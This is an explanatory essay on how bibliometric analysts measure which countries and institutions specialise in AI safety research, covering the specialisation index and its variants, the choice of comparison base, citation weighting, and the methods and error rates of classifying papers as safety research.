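# Measuring which countries and institutions specialise in AI safety research

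## What it means to specialise in AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend without harmful side effects. Universities, companies and public bodies in many countries publish it. Analysts trace where it comes from using bibliometrics, the study of research through counts of publications, citations and authors. Counting papers shows which countries and institutions produce the most. A country or institution specialises in AI safety if the field makes up an unusually large share of its research. Analysts measure this with the specialisation index, borrowed from trade economics, which divides the field's share of a country's or institution's papers by the field's share of the world's papers. A country with few papers can therefore have a higher index than one that publishes many more.

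### The field and three of its areas

No authority defines the limits of AI safety research, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University had to write its own definition before it could count AI safety papers in its Research Almanac. Under that definition, a paper must bear directly on whether AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal adverse side effects, when used in the real world. The definition emphasises real use because a system can do well on its developers' test data and then encounter different data, different demands or malicious inputs. Developers often do not state their intentions, so ETO infers them. For example, it assumes that the designers of a credit-scoring program do not intend illegal discrimination, so research on bias in such a program counts as safety research. A paper on making AI systems more accurate in general does not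 count.

Every count of AI safety research depends on how its makers define the field. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) includes only technical research and leaves out legal, political and social work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe open tension between AI safety and the neighbouring field of AI ethics.

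Three areas within the field come up repeatedly. One is interpretability, which is research on how a trained model works inside. CSET points out that people can easily look inside a model, but they cannot make sense of the millions or billions of numbers there unaided. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 papers, lists among its influential studies one on "concept activation vectors", a method for networks that classify images. A researcher collects pictures that share a nameable concept, such as stripes, and finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to it. The researcher then measures how much a small step in that direction changes the network's confidence that a picture shows, say, a zebra.

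Robustness research aims to keep models reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Attackers may craft inputs that make a model fail, or tamper with the data it learns from. Other failures are accidental, as when someone uses a model in a setting its training did not cover. The same review lists a benchmark for accidental failures, which adds noise, blur and effects such as fog to ordinary test photographs and measures how much accuracy image classifiers lose.

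Evaluations test what a model can do, tends to do, or can be misused for. An early example, also in the review, concerns programs that learn by trial and error, which may have to cause an accident to learn to avoid it. The researchers built simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal among hazards, and scored each learning method on both its success and the hazards it ran into. Evaluations of language models often use the same design with different tasks. The areas also overlap. The study with the degraded photographs is both a test and robustness research, so anyone who counts the areas separately has to assign it to one or count it twice.

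### What a dataset of papers contains

A bibliometric dataset consists mostly of records about papers, with the full text only sometimes attached. ETO's counts come from the Merged Academic Corpus, which, according to ETO's *Documentation*, covers more than 280 million articles, including preprints and working papers. A record has fields for the paper's title, abstract, year, journal or conference, authors, the organisation each author names on the paper (the affiliation), the country of that organisation, the citations the paper makes and receives, and subject labels. The affiliation on a paper's record doesn't change when an author moves, so a professor who leaves Georgetown for Oxford remains a Georgetown author on everything published before the move.

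Software fills in much of each paper's record. *How it's built* describes the steps for OpenAlex, a free dataset that is one of the five sources of ETO's corpus. Programs merge duplicate records, identify which "J. Smith" wrote which paper, match loosely written addresses to institutions and countries, assign topics from the title and abstract, and link each reference list to the works it cites. Any of these steps can go wrong, and some fields stay empty. In ETO's corpus, 51% of articles have no abstract, 21% have no author data, and 28% of the distinct organisations have no country.

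ETO adds the label "AI safety" itself, using a classifier, a program that labels each paper as belonging to a field or not. ETO applies the label only to articles with an English title or abstract, which excludes work that appears solely in Chinese. Unpublished work is also missing. ETO warns that companies and armed forces may never publish their research, and that it cannot estimate how much of this work exists. Since companies do part of the world's AI safety research, the gap could be large.

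### Most, best, and most inclined

Three questions about such data are easy to run together: who publishes most, who publishes best, and whose research leans towards safety.

Counting articles shows how much AI safety research a country produces. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles for the United States from 2019 to 2024 and 6,772 for China, far ahead of Germany with 2,588 and the United Kingdom with 2,471. An article counts for a country if at least one of its authors works there, so a paper with authors in several countries is included in each country's total.

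Quality is harder to measure because the dataset does not record it. Analysts use citations instead, which reflect the attention of other researchers and are at best a rough guide to merit. Among the ten largest producers, Australia has the highest average, with 50.9 citations per article against 48.1 for the United States and 35.5 for China, though it publishes only a tenth as many articles as the United States. Another measure counts only highly cited articles, meaning the most-cited tenth of the field's articles in each year. The United States again comes first on this measure, with 1,643, and Singapore is seventh with 165, although it is not among the ten largest producers. Singapore can have no more AI safety articles than Japan, which is tenth by volume with 931, so at least 17% of Singapore's articles are highly cited, compared with about 14% of American ones.

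Which institution publishes the best research depends on the measure used. Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles, 646 to Tsinghua University's 588, but Tsinghua has more highly cited ones, 145 to 126. Carnegie Mellon's highly cited articles average 366 citations each, more than twice Tsinghua's 163. Specialists' intuitive judgements might well differ from all of these measures.

None of these figures shows whether a country specialises in AI safety, because that depends on how much of its research is about safety. China is the clearest example. It is second in the world by volume, but ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, with data up to 2023, found Chinese authors less prevalent in AI safety than in AI research as a whole. Safety made up only about 2% of all AI research in those data.

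A small country can specialise in AI safety research without leading it, as an invented example shows. Suppose the world publishes 100,000 AI papers, of which 2,000 concern safety.

| | AI papers | AI safety papers | Safety as a share of own AI papers | Share of the world's AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large country | 30,000 | 540 | 1.8% | 27% |
| Small country | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 2.5% |
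| World | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 100% |

The small country specialises in AI safety because its researchers devote two and a half times the world average share of their effort to it. The large country does not, because its researchers devote slightly less than the average share, even though it produces more than ten times as many safety papers and would top most rankings. These figures do not measure the quality of the small country's fifty papers.

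The result also depends on the comparison base, the larger set of papers within which AI safety's share is calculated. The base here is all AI papers. If it were all scientific papers, a country that does a lot of AI research could appear to specialise in AI safety even if its AI researchers devoted a smaller share of their papers to safety than those in other countries.

### From cloth and wine to papers

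The reasoning behind the index comes from the economics of trade. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the economist David Ricardo imagined England and Portugal both making cloth and wine. In England a certain quantity of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year, and a certain quantity of wine takes 120. In Portugal the same quantities take 90 and 80. Portugal needs less labour for both, but both countries still gain if England makes the cloth, Portugal makes the wine, and they exchange these quantities one for one. England then obtains its wine for the labour of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal obtains its cloth for the labour of 80 instead of 90. Together they get the same goods with 360 men instead of 390. Each country specialises in the good where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest, which economists call its comparative advantage.

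Nobody can readily observe what every good would cost in every country if there were no trade. In *Trade Liberalisation and 'Revealed' Comparative Advantage* (1965), Béla Balassa proposed looking at what countries actually sell instead. If a good makes up a larger share of a country's exports than of the world's exports, the country presumably has an advantage in it, which is "revealed" by the trade figures. Balassa's *A 'Stages Approach' to Comparative Advantage* (1979) used only exports because tariffs and other protection distort what a country imports. Inferring real advantage from export shares can still go wrong, since a subsidy can increase exports of a good that a country makes at high cost. Hillman's *Observations on the relation between "revealed comparative advantage" and comparative advantage* (1980) examined how Balassa's index relates to the relative prices that would hold before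 trade.

Researchers who measure scientific output began using the same calculation in the 1970s. J. D. Frame proposed an "activity index" in a 1977 article on research in Latin America and the Caribbean. Todeschini and Baccini (2016) note in *Handbook of Bibliometric Indicators* that it has the same structure as Balassa's index, with publications in place of exports. In *Relative indicators and relational charts for comparative assessment of publication output*, Schubert and Braun (1986) argued for comparing each number with a standard for its own field, because scientists in different fields, such as chemistry and mathematics, publish and cite at such different rates that their raw numbers are not comparable. They applied the approach to chemistry in 25 countries.

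Balassa wanted to detect an advantage in trade. Braun, Glänzel and Schubert (1992) interpret the activity index, used for science, more modestly as a measure of the "relative research effort" that a country devotes to a field. Their book, *Országok, szakterületek, folyóiratok tudománymetriai mutatószámai 1981-1985*, is a Hungarian volume of indicators for countries, fields and journals. They add that no country can score high in every field, because its scores, properly averaged, come to one. The more modest interpretation seems right for AI safety, because a large share of papers is weaker evidence of ability than a large share of exports. Exporters lose customers if their goods are overpriced or poorly made, but a laboratory can keep publishing dull safety papers for as long as somebody funds it.

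Specialisation in science has many causes besides ability. *The latent structure of global scientific development* (2021) applies the trade index to countries across 143 disciplines. It shows that cancer research is concentrated in countries with high cancer mortality and in rich countries that can afford clinical research. Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan are relatively strong in applied physics, perhaps because of Soviet-era priorities.

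A country's specialisation can change even if its own output stays the same. Ronald Rousseau, in the newsletter of the International Society for Scientometrics and Informetrics (2012), gives the example of American physics, whose activity index may rise simply because China publishes more chemistry. Similarly, a country's index for AI safety, measured against all AI papers, would rise if researchers elsewhere published many more papers on computer vision.

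### Who wants the answer

Governments already commission indicators of this general kind. ISSI reported that a university consortium designs them for the Flemish government to monitor research in Flanders. For AI safety, ETO's *Introducing Research Almanac* offers data for answering questions such as which companies publish the most highly cited articles.

The right measure depends on the decision. A funder with money for a new interpretability group may want a place with many colleagues and students nearby, which plain counts can help to find. A funder who would rather fill a gap can look for countries with a lot of AI research and a low index for safety. A government with a small research budget needs to know where its own researchers already lean, so that it can choose which areas to build up at home and which to leave to partners abroad. Safety institutes, the public bodies that test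 advanced AI models and study their risks, would do well to look at leanings and citations together, and then read the papers, when they pick foreign partners for joint work.

The index suits some of these purposes poorly. Suppose a minister doubles funding for AI safety and the country's researchers double their safety papers. If the rest of the world triples its safety papers and output in other fields stays the same, the country's index falls and the programme looks like a failure. Rousseau (2018) looked for an indicator better suited to policy than the activity index.

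## How the specialisation index is calculated

Four counts of papers go into the specialisation index. For AI safety, with all AI papers as the comparison base, they are the country's safety papers (s), the country's AI papers (n), the world's safety papers (S) and the world's AI papers (N). The formula is:

I = (s / n) ÷ (S / N)

The first fraction is safety's share of the country's AI papers, and the second is safety's share of the world's AI papers. An index of 1 means the country devotes the average share of its AI research to safety, 2 means twice the average, and 0 means it has no safety papers. The formula also works for an institution or a single researcher. *Evaluating the state-of-the-art in mapping research spaces* (Azevedo and Murai, 2021) used it for scientists, institutions and regions when testing ways to predict which new fields Brazilian researchers would enter.

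An invented world with three countries shows the arithmetic.

| | AI papers | AI safety papers | Safety as a share of AI papers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 2 |
| B | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| C | 5,000 | 180 | 3.6% | 1.2 |
| World | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 1 |

A and B publish the same number of safety papers, but A's index is four times as high because B has four times as many AI papers. C publishes the most safety papers but specialises in safety only slightly.

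Two rearrangements of the formula give the same numbers and are often easier to think with. One divides the country's share of the world's safety papers by its share of the world's AI papers. A writes 20% of the safety papers and 10% of the AI papers, so its index is again 2. The other divides the number of safety papers a country has by the number it would have at the world's average rate. At that rate, 3%, A would have 30 safety papers, B 120 and C 150. They actually have 60, 60 and 180. This reading has a precedent in trade economics. Hoen and Oosterhaven (2001), in *On the measurement of comparative advantage*, credit Kunimoto with proposing in 1977 to use only indices that compare actual with expected trade. The expected number is worth working out even when only the index is wanted, because two papers where one was expected also give an index of 2, but are much weaker evidence than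 A's 60 where 30 were expected.

### What the formula implies

Not every country can specialise in AI safety. Multiplying a country's index by its share of the world's AI papers gives its share of the world's safety papers, and these shares must add up to 1. Here, 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1. So if one country's index is above 1, at least one other country's must be below 1. The index also cannot show whether the world does enough safety research, because if all three countries doubled safety's share of their AI papers, every index would stay the same.

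The unweighted average of the indices is 1.23 rather than 1. Hoen and Oosterhaven explain why such averages come out too high. Suppose there are only two countries, and one devotes twice as large a share to a field as the other. Measured against each other, they have indices of 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, although one country's surplus exactly mirrors the other's deficit. The average of any positive number and its inverse is above 1 unless both are 1. A few very high values can raise the average much further. In Hoen and Oosterhaven's data on Dutch exports in 1997, the average index across a few hundred classes of goods was 3.1, and it fell by 38% when they dropped the single highest value. An average index above 1 for a group of European countries, for example, is therefore no evidence that the group specialises in safety research. To find out whether it does, an analyst should add up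 the group's papers and calculate one index from the totals.

The highest possible value of the index depends on the field and on the country's size. Safety's share of a country's AI papers cannot exceed 100%, so the index cannot exceed one divided by safety's share of the world's AI papers. In the invented world that limit is 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33, which only a country that published nothing but safety papers could reach. A country also cannot write more than all of the world's safety papers, so its index cannot exceed one divided by its own share of the world's AI papers. C has half the AI papers, so its index could not exceed 2 even if it wrote all 300 safety papers. A's limit is 10. Small countries, and especially institutions, can therefore top a ranking with values that the United States or China could not reach, whatever their researchers worked on.

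The index has a higher maximum in narrower fields and tends to take more extreme values there. Hoen and Oosterhaven found that the highest Dutch index was 2.8 when they sorted exports into ten broad classes and 314.6 when they used a few hundred. Some of this is unavoidable, because splitting a field in two always gives a country one index above its index for the whole field and one below, unless all three are equal. A country's index for interpretability can therefore easily be higher than its index for AI safety as a whole without being unusually high compared with other countries' indices for interpretability.

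### When other countries change

A country's index can change a lot because of what other countries publish. Suppose B doubles its AI papers on subjects other than safety, from 3,940 to 7,880. The world total rises to 13,940 AI papers, so the 300 on safety make up 2.15% of it instead of 3%. A still devotes 6% of its papers to safety, but its index rises from 2 to 2.8, and C's rises from 1.2 to 1.7.

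Rousseau (2018), in *The F-measure for Research Priority*, argues that this kind of dependence makes the index unsuitable for science policy. In one example, a small country leads the world in a field with an index of 5.33, ahead of a larger country with 4.48. The larger country then publishes 17,000 fewer papers in other fields and no more papers in the field itself, and takes the lead by 5.34 to 5.28.

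In the ISSI newsletter, Rousseau had earlier defended the index against a similar objection, arguing that it is a ratio of two ratios and should move when either changes. If the world publishes more AI papers but no more safety papers, safety becomes less important worldwide, so it becomes relatively more important in a country where its importance has not changed. This defence seems right to me when the index is used to measure how much a country leans towards a field. It also covers the example with the 17,000 papers, since the larger country does concentrate more on the field afterwards. The objection is much stronger when a government treats the index as a score for its own policy.

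In practice, this matters more in some fields than in others. Rousseau describes a 2014 study in which Aksnes, van Leeuwen and Sivertsen examined whether the boom in Chinese publications had distorted the measured profile of the Netherlands. They could see China's influence, especially in the last decade they covered, but the basic Dutch profile stayed the same.

In *Reflections on the activity index and related indicators*, Rousseau and Yang (2012) object that a country with an index above 1 can lower it by publishing more in the field. In an example that Rousseau repeats, a country has 200 papers, 190 of them in a field that has 200 papers worldwide, and the world has 400 papers in all fields. The country's index is 1.9. When it publishes ten more papers in the field, the index drops to 1.86, because the field's share of the world's papers rises faster than its share of the country's. This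 can happen only if the country's share of the field's papers and the field's share of the country's papers add up to more than about 1, so the country must write most of the field's papers or devote most of its own papers to the field. In the invented world, C would need to have written at least 292 of the 300 safety papers before one more could lower its index. A tiny country whose ten AI papers all concerned safety would also lower its index by publishing an eleventh, but only from 33.3 to 33.2. Rousseau and Yang thought the problem had no serious consequences for some practical applications, and it can safely be ignored for countries' AI safety research.

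Rousseau's proposed replacement, the F-measure, leaves out the world's total output. It combines a country's share of the world's safety papers (s / S) with safety's share of the country's AI papers (s / n), using the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either share is low. The formula simplifies to:

F = 2s / (S + n)

The F-measure is 0.092 for A, 0.028 for B and 0.068 for C, and A's value does not depend on how many papers B publishes on other subjects. If A doubled its safety papers while the rest of the world tripled its own, A's specialisation index would fall from 2 to 1.4, but its F-measure would rise from 0.092 to 0.126.

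The F-measure no longer measures only how strongly a country leans towards safety research. If there are 300 safety papers in the world, a country with 3 safety papers among 100 AI papers has an F-measure of 0.015, and a country with 150 among 5,000 has 0.057, although both devote exactly 3% of their AI research to safety. A government can use the F-measure to follow its own progress, but a ranking of countries would partly reflect how much AI research they produce. Rousseau also concedes that the criticism of the index fails where the totals are fixed, because each additional paper in one field then replaces a paper in another.

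### Choosing the comparison base

The same papers can give opposite results with different comparison bases. Suppose that 60 of the invented world's 300 safety papers concern interpretability: 9 from A, 18 from B and 33 from C. One can compare these with all safety papers or with all AI papers. A simple rule connects the results:

index of interpretability against all AI = index of interpretability against AI safety × index of AI safety against all AI

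The rule holds because, for both the country and the world, interpretability's share of AI papers equals its share of safety papers multiplied by safety's share of AI papers.

| | Interpretability papers | Interpretability against AI safety | AI safety against all AI | Interpretability against all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 18 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 33 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

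Interpretability makes up 15% of A's safety papers, compared with 20% worldwide. But A does so much safety research that interpretability is still an unusually large share of its AI research. B's safety researchers favour interpretability, but B has so little safety research relative to its AI output that interpretability is an unusually small share of its AI papers. C is close to average on both measures, but scores above 1 on one and below 1 on the other.

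The right base depends on the question. The base should be AI safety papers if a funder wants to know what a country's safety researchers prefer to work on, and all AI papers if the funder wants to know how common interpretability research is among the country's AI researchers. A high value measured against all AI papers may only reflect a general leaning towards safety, so it is best to give both values.

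The rule also applies to wider bases, such as all science. Suppose the invented world publishes 100,000 scientific papers, of which B publishes 16,000. AI makes up 25% of B's papers and 10% of the world's, so B's index for AI is 2.5. B's index for AI safety is 0.5 when the base is AI papers. When the base is all science, it rises to 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which moves B from below 1 to above it.

Published studies use both wide and narrow bases. *The latent structure of global scientific development* compares each discipline with everything in the Web of Science, a large database of journal articles. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, stay within AI. They sorted 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and compared each country's share of a topic with the world's. Japan's narrow strength in robotics and manufacturing, for example, is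 relative to the rest of AI, so Japan could show it whether it did a great deal of AI research or very little. Their base includes only papers from selected conferences and journals and leaves out workshop papers, so a country's index could differ in a broader collection. Rousseau mentions a study of hepatitis research in which the index depended on whether the papers came from PubMed, the whole Web of Science or only its life-science part.

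Analysts must also decide whether to include a country in its own comparison base. Hoen and Oosterhaven argue against it, because each country pulls the average towards itself. When each country is compared only with the other two, A's index rises from 2 to 2.25, B's falls from 0.5 to 0.38 and C's rises from 1.2 to 1.5. Each index stays on the same side of 1, but C's lean towards safety, measured as its distance above 1, more than doubles because C makes up half of the usual base. The effect matters most for the United States and China. However, leaving each country out means comparing every country with a different group, and the weighted average of the indices is no longer 1. Most studies keep the country in, which is convenient for rankings but understates how unusual the largest producers are.

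### Variants of the index

The plain ratio is lopsided. A devotes twice the average share to safety and B devotes half the average share, so they are equally unusual, but A's index is 1 above the neutral value and B's is only 0.5 below it. Several variants correct this or other faults. In the table, M is the highest possible index for the field, which is about 33 here.

| Variant | Formula | Neutral value | A | B | C |
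|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | I | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Logarithm | ln I | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.18 |
| Symmetric | (I − 1) / (I + 1) | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.09 |
| Standardised | I / 2 up to I = 1; above that, 0.5 + (I − 1) / (2(M − 1)) | 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.25 | 0.503 |
| Difference | s / n − S / N | 0 | 0.03 | −0.015 | 0.006 |
| Normalised difference | (s − nS / N) / N | 0 | 0.003 | −0.006 | 0.003 |

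All six put A and C above the neutral value and B below it. Within a single field, the first five always rank countries in the same order, so the choice among them matters mainly when someone averages the values, uses them in a regression or compares different fields.

Taking the logarithm makes doubling and halving equal and opposite changes, and it turns the multiplication rule for comparison bases into addition. It works less well for countries with few or no safety papers. A country with none has no value, because zero has no logarithm. For a country with 1,000 AI papers, going from one safety paper to two raises the value by 0.69, which is as large as the difference between an average country and country A.

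The symmetric index avoids this by running from −1, for no papers in the field, towards +1. Laursen (2015), in *Revealed comparative advantage and the alternatives as measures of international specialization*, argues that anyone who uses Balassa's ratio should adjust it in this way. Laursen's evidence comes partly from regressions, where common statistical tests assume that the errors follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. A few very large ratios can violate that assumption. However, the symmetric index also squeezes high values together. A ratio of 10 becomes 0.82 and 20 becomes 0.90, so a twofold difference is barely visible on a chart.

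The symmetric index can also mislead at its upper end. In *On standardization of the Activity Index*, Stare and Kejžar (2014) point out that the highest value a country can reach depends on the field and may be far below 1. According to Rousseau's summary of their work, the maximum for the natural sciences in 2005–2009 was only 0.32, because the field makes up about half of all papers. They concluded that the maximum differs too much between fields to trust conclusions from either the ratio or the symmetric index, and proposed the standardised version, which takes the maximum into account. For AI safety, however, the standardised index works less well than the symmetric one. At a world share of 3%, the symmetric index can reach 0.94, which is close enough to 1. The standardised index places A at 0.515 and C at 0.503, so it barely distinguishes a country with twice the average share from an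 average one.

Hoen and Oosterhaven prefer to subtract the world's share from the country's instead of dividing by it. A country's differences add up to zero across all fields, however finely the fields are divided, so their average has a clear meaning. When they compared Dutch and Polish exports across years and types of trade data, the distribution of the differences also varied less than that of the ratios in 40 of 45 comparisons. But a small field can only produce small shortfalls. B devotes only half the average share to safety, yet its difference of −0.015 looks slight next to what is possible in a large field such as computer vision. Hoen and Oosterhaven accept that the ratio brings out small sectors and the difference large ones, and that policymakers should choose according to which they care about. That is a good reason to keep the ratio for a field as small as AI safety. *Consistency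 of the proposed additive measures of revealed comparative advantage* also finds inconsistencies in the subtractive measures that may obscure comparisons, and proposes alternatives of the same general type.

The normalised difference is the gap between a country's actual and expected safety papers, divided by the world's total. The values add up to zero across countries, which makes it easy to see which countries account for the surplus. A and C each have 30 more safety papers than expected, and B has 60 fewer. A and C therefore get the same value, though A devotes 6% of its AI research to safety and C only 3.6%. Like the F-measure, this variant partly measures size.

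Many studies reduce the index to a yes or no. Zhou and colleagues count a country as specialised in a topic if its index is above 1, and examine which specialisations it gains from one decade to the next. *Unfolding the innovation system for the development of countries* (2017) uses nearly the same cut-off for science, technology and production. A cut-off removes the problem of extreme values, but it puts C in the same class as A, and a country can change class because of a handful of papers.

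### Weighting papers by citations

All of these variants give a dull paper the same weight as an influential one. Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2014), in *A new bibliometric approach to assess the scientific specialization of regions*, replaced the count of papers with a measure of their reception. They divided each Italian paper's citations by the average for other Italian papers from the same year and subject, and added up the results for each region and field. They then calculated Balassa's ratio from these sums and converted it to a scale from −100 to +100:

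100 × tanh(ln I)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, keeps the result between −100 and 100. The expression equals 100 × (I² − 1) / (I² + 1), so a ratio of 2 becomes 60. The same ratio gives 33 on the symmetric index multiplied by 100, so scores from the two scales are not comparable.

The correction for a paper's age is needed because older papers have had more time to collect citations. Without it, a country that started safety research early could appear more specialised than a newcomer with the same balance of papers. *Unfolding the innovation system for the development of countries* makes a similar correction.

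Weighting papers by citations can change the index considerably. Suppose A's safety papers receive half the average number of citations for their field and year, B's receive one and a half times the average, and all other papers receive the average. A's index falls from 2 to 1.03, and B's rises from 0.5 to 0.74. A's researchers still devote four times as large a share of their papers to safety as B's do, but the weighted index no longer shows this. Weighting may improve the index as a way to find research that others notice, but not as a way to find out what a country's researchers choose to work on. Reporting the unweighted index and the citations separately is clearer.

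Small places can still have extreme values after weighting. In the Italian study, Valle d'Aosta, a region with 126,000 inhabitants and 30 publications in five years, scored 100 in operations research, while Lombardy, one of the largest regions, did not reach 70 in any field.

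## Deciding which papers count as AI safety research

The specialisation index requires counts of AI safety papers for the country and for the world. No database provides these counts, so analysts have to define the field and apply that definition to far more papers than anyone can read. They have trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples, combined keywords with citation links, collected the output of known safety laboratories, and used language models to classify papers by their abstracts. These methods include different papers, and each makes mistakes that can change a country's index.

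Three rates describe how accurately papers are labelled as AI safety research. Precision is the share of labelled papers that belong to the field, recall is the share of the field's papers that are labelled, and the false-positive rate is the share of papers outside the field that are labelled.

### ETO's trained classifier

ETO turned its definition into lists of topics before labelling any papers. Robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, monitoring and the testing of deployed systems usually count. So do practical governance measures, such as training for developers and users. Public policy research usually does not, because it mostly concerns the incentives of other actors. Most privacy research is also excluded, as are research agendas and philosophical arguments about what fairness means. Some of the distinctions are fine. For example, a paper on making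 a system follow utilitarian values probably counts, while one arguing that AI developers should prefer utilitarian ethics probably does not. A strict reading of the rule against research agendas would exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which set much of the field's technical programme.

ETO's staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that might concern safety and marked each one as safety research or not. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them again, and the two sets of labels agreed in 75% of cases, which is modest. If 31% of those articles concerned safety, a share derived below, two people who each marked a random 31% as safety research would already agree on 57%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would then be about 0.42.

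To train a model on more than these articles, ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 labelling rules. Of the rules, 69 check an article's title, abstract, venue or year for words, text patterns or dates, and 14 depend on which group of similar texts the article belongs to. Each rule that applies to an article counts as a rough vote on its label. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on a set of development articles. Those articles received an average of 5.3 votes each, and about a tenth received conflicting votes. ETO used software to combine the votes into provisional labels, then trained a statistical model on those labels. The finished classifier runs only on articles that another program has identified as AI research, so that program's errors affect both the safety count and the comparison base.

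On a held-out validation set, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. ETO's staff did not consider about a quarter of the articles it labelled as safety research to be safety research, and it missed about a fifth of the articles they did.

The reported scores also reveal how common safety articles were in the validation set. ETO gives an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 76.3% for safety articles, and an average F1 of 82.5% for safety and non-safety articles. The score for non-safety articles must therefore be 2 × 82.5 − 76.3 = 88.7%. Suppose that x of every 100 validation articles concerned safety. The classifier correctly labelled 0.798x and missed 0.202x. Since the correct labels were 73.1% of all labels, it also labelled 0.294x articles wrongly. That leaves 100 − 1.294x articles that it correctly left unlabelled, so:

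2(100 − 1.294x) ÷ [2(100 − 1.294x) + 0.496x] = 0.887

The solution is x ≈ 31. Per 1,000 validation articles, the results were roughly these:

| | Labelled as safety | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 247 | 62 | 309 |
| Other articles | 91 | 600 | 691 |

The classifier agreed with the staff on 847 of the 1,000 articles (85%), whereas two sets of human labels agreed on 75% of the articles that were labelled twice. Unless those articles were unusually hard to classify, a better program would help little until people agreed more about what counts as AI safety research.

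Safety articles are far rarer in the whole corpus than in the validation set. They made up about 2% of AI articles in ETO's data up to 2023, and about 3% in its current counts, where the American total and share imply some 56,000 safety articles worldwide from 2019 to 2024. This affects precision, because the classifier has more non-safety articles to mislabel. In the validation set it wrongly labelled 91 of 691, a false-positive rate of 13%. The rate in the corpus must be lower, since at 13% the classifier would have wrongly labelled more than 12% of all AI articles as safety research, and it labelled only about 3% in total. The staff had deliberately gathered articles for validation that might concern safety, and an ordinary paper on speech recognition is much easier to rule out. But nobody has published the false-positive rate for ordinary AI papers. Precision in the corpus would be about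 74%, almost the same as in validation, if that rate were 0.8%, but only about 51% if it were 1.5%.

### Keywords, citation clusters and reading by hand

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, started from a map made by CSET, ETO's parent centre, which grouped papers into clusters according to their citations. They looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal. Because the clusters are based on citations, a paper can belong to a safety cluster without using any of the words an analyst would search for.

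They first drew up a list of keywords such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning", leaving out "distributional shift" because too many other areas use it. They then found 42 clusters of papers in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and dropped those on unrelated subjects such as spelling correction and health records, which left 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of these to estimate the share of relevant papers, and discarded every cluster where it was below 40%. The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers.

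Every paper in a chosen cluster counts, whether or not it concerns safety. Toner and Acharya estimate that 62% to 96% of papers are relevant, depending on the cluster, give or take ten points. Together, these estimates imply a precision of about 84%. By the same estimates, the five clusters discarded in the last step held only about 530 relevant papers. Recall is unknown because Toner and Acharya did not inspect safety papers scattered through other clusters. Some work on reward learning, for example, may sit in a cluster about reinforcement learning in general. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is also missing from the eight chosen clusters. It belongs to a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, which Toner and Acharya described separately because it was not mainly technical.

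The method favours topics whose authors cite one another heavily. One cluster, almost entirely about adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail), supplied 4,406 papers, or 29% of the total. Another 2,252 came from a cluster on robots that learn from people, mostly by imitation, which Toner and Acharya called a borderline inclusion. A country with many roboticists could therefore appear to specialise in AI safety even if few of them were concerned with unintended behaviour. The clusters are also hard to reuse because CSET rebuilt the map before the study came out, leaving only approximate matches.

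Measured this way, AI safety made up less than 1% of AI research, compared with 2% to 3% in ETO's estimate. The two methods cover different years and also define AI safety differently. ETO counts research on bias and fairness, which the keywords leave out.

### Lists of laboratories and authors

Some researchers begin with people known to work on safety instead of searching the literature. To compare AI safety with AI ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added work from 35 laboratories and individual authors to an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers, reaching 1,780 papers. They included preprints from the laboratories' websites because new safety research often appears there first. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, but AI ethics has two, so they used the full proceedings of both, 1,775 papers, to represent ethics. A fairness study published at either conference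 therefore counts as ethics, even if its authors call it safety research.

Such a list gives a good picture of what prominent safety researchers do, but it leaves out most of the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to find the safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences, then checked them for ties to a curated list of safety organisations and funders. It found such ties in only about 600 of some 2,300 papers. The share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so a fixed list covers less of the field as more outsiders join it.

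Lists have a worse fault when used for a specialisation index. They credit safety papers only to institutions that somebody thought to include, so the ranking partly reflects the compiler's prior opinion. *Safety blogs* avoids some of this by collecting everything that OpenAI and Anthropic post as research and everything in Google DeepMind's index of papers, then using a language model to judge from the titles which items concern safety. This also covers work that may never reach a bibliometric database. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) similarly uses keywords to label papers on generative AI from chosen companies and universities. Both can show how a listed organisation divides its effort, but not whether it leans towards safety more than others do, because neither can supply the worldwide share of research that concerns safety.

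### Labelling by language models

A language model can apply a written definition without thousands of training examples. It can also use context, which matters because "alignment" may refer to human values or to lining up two medical images. ETO's label for AI safety predates this approach, but ETO now uses a language model to find papers on two newer subjects, language models and chip design.

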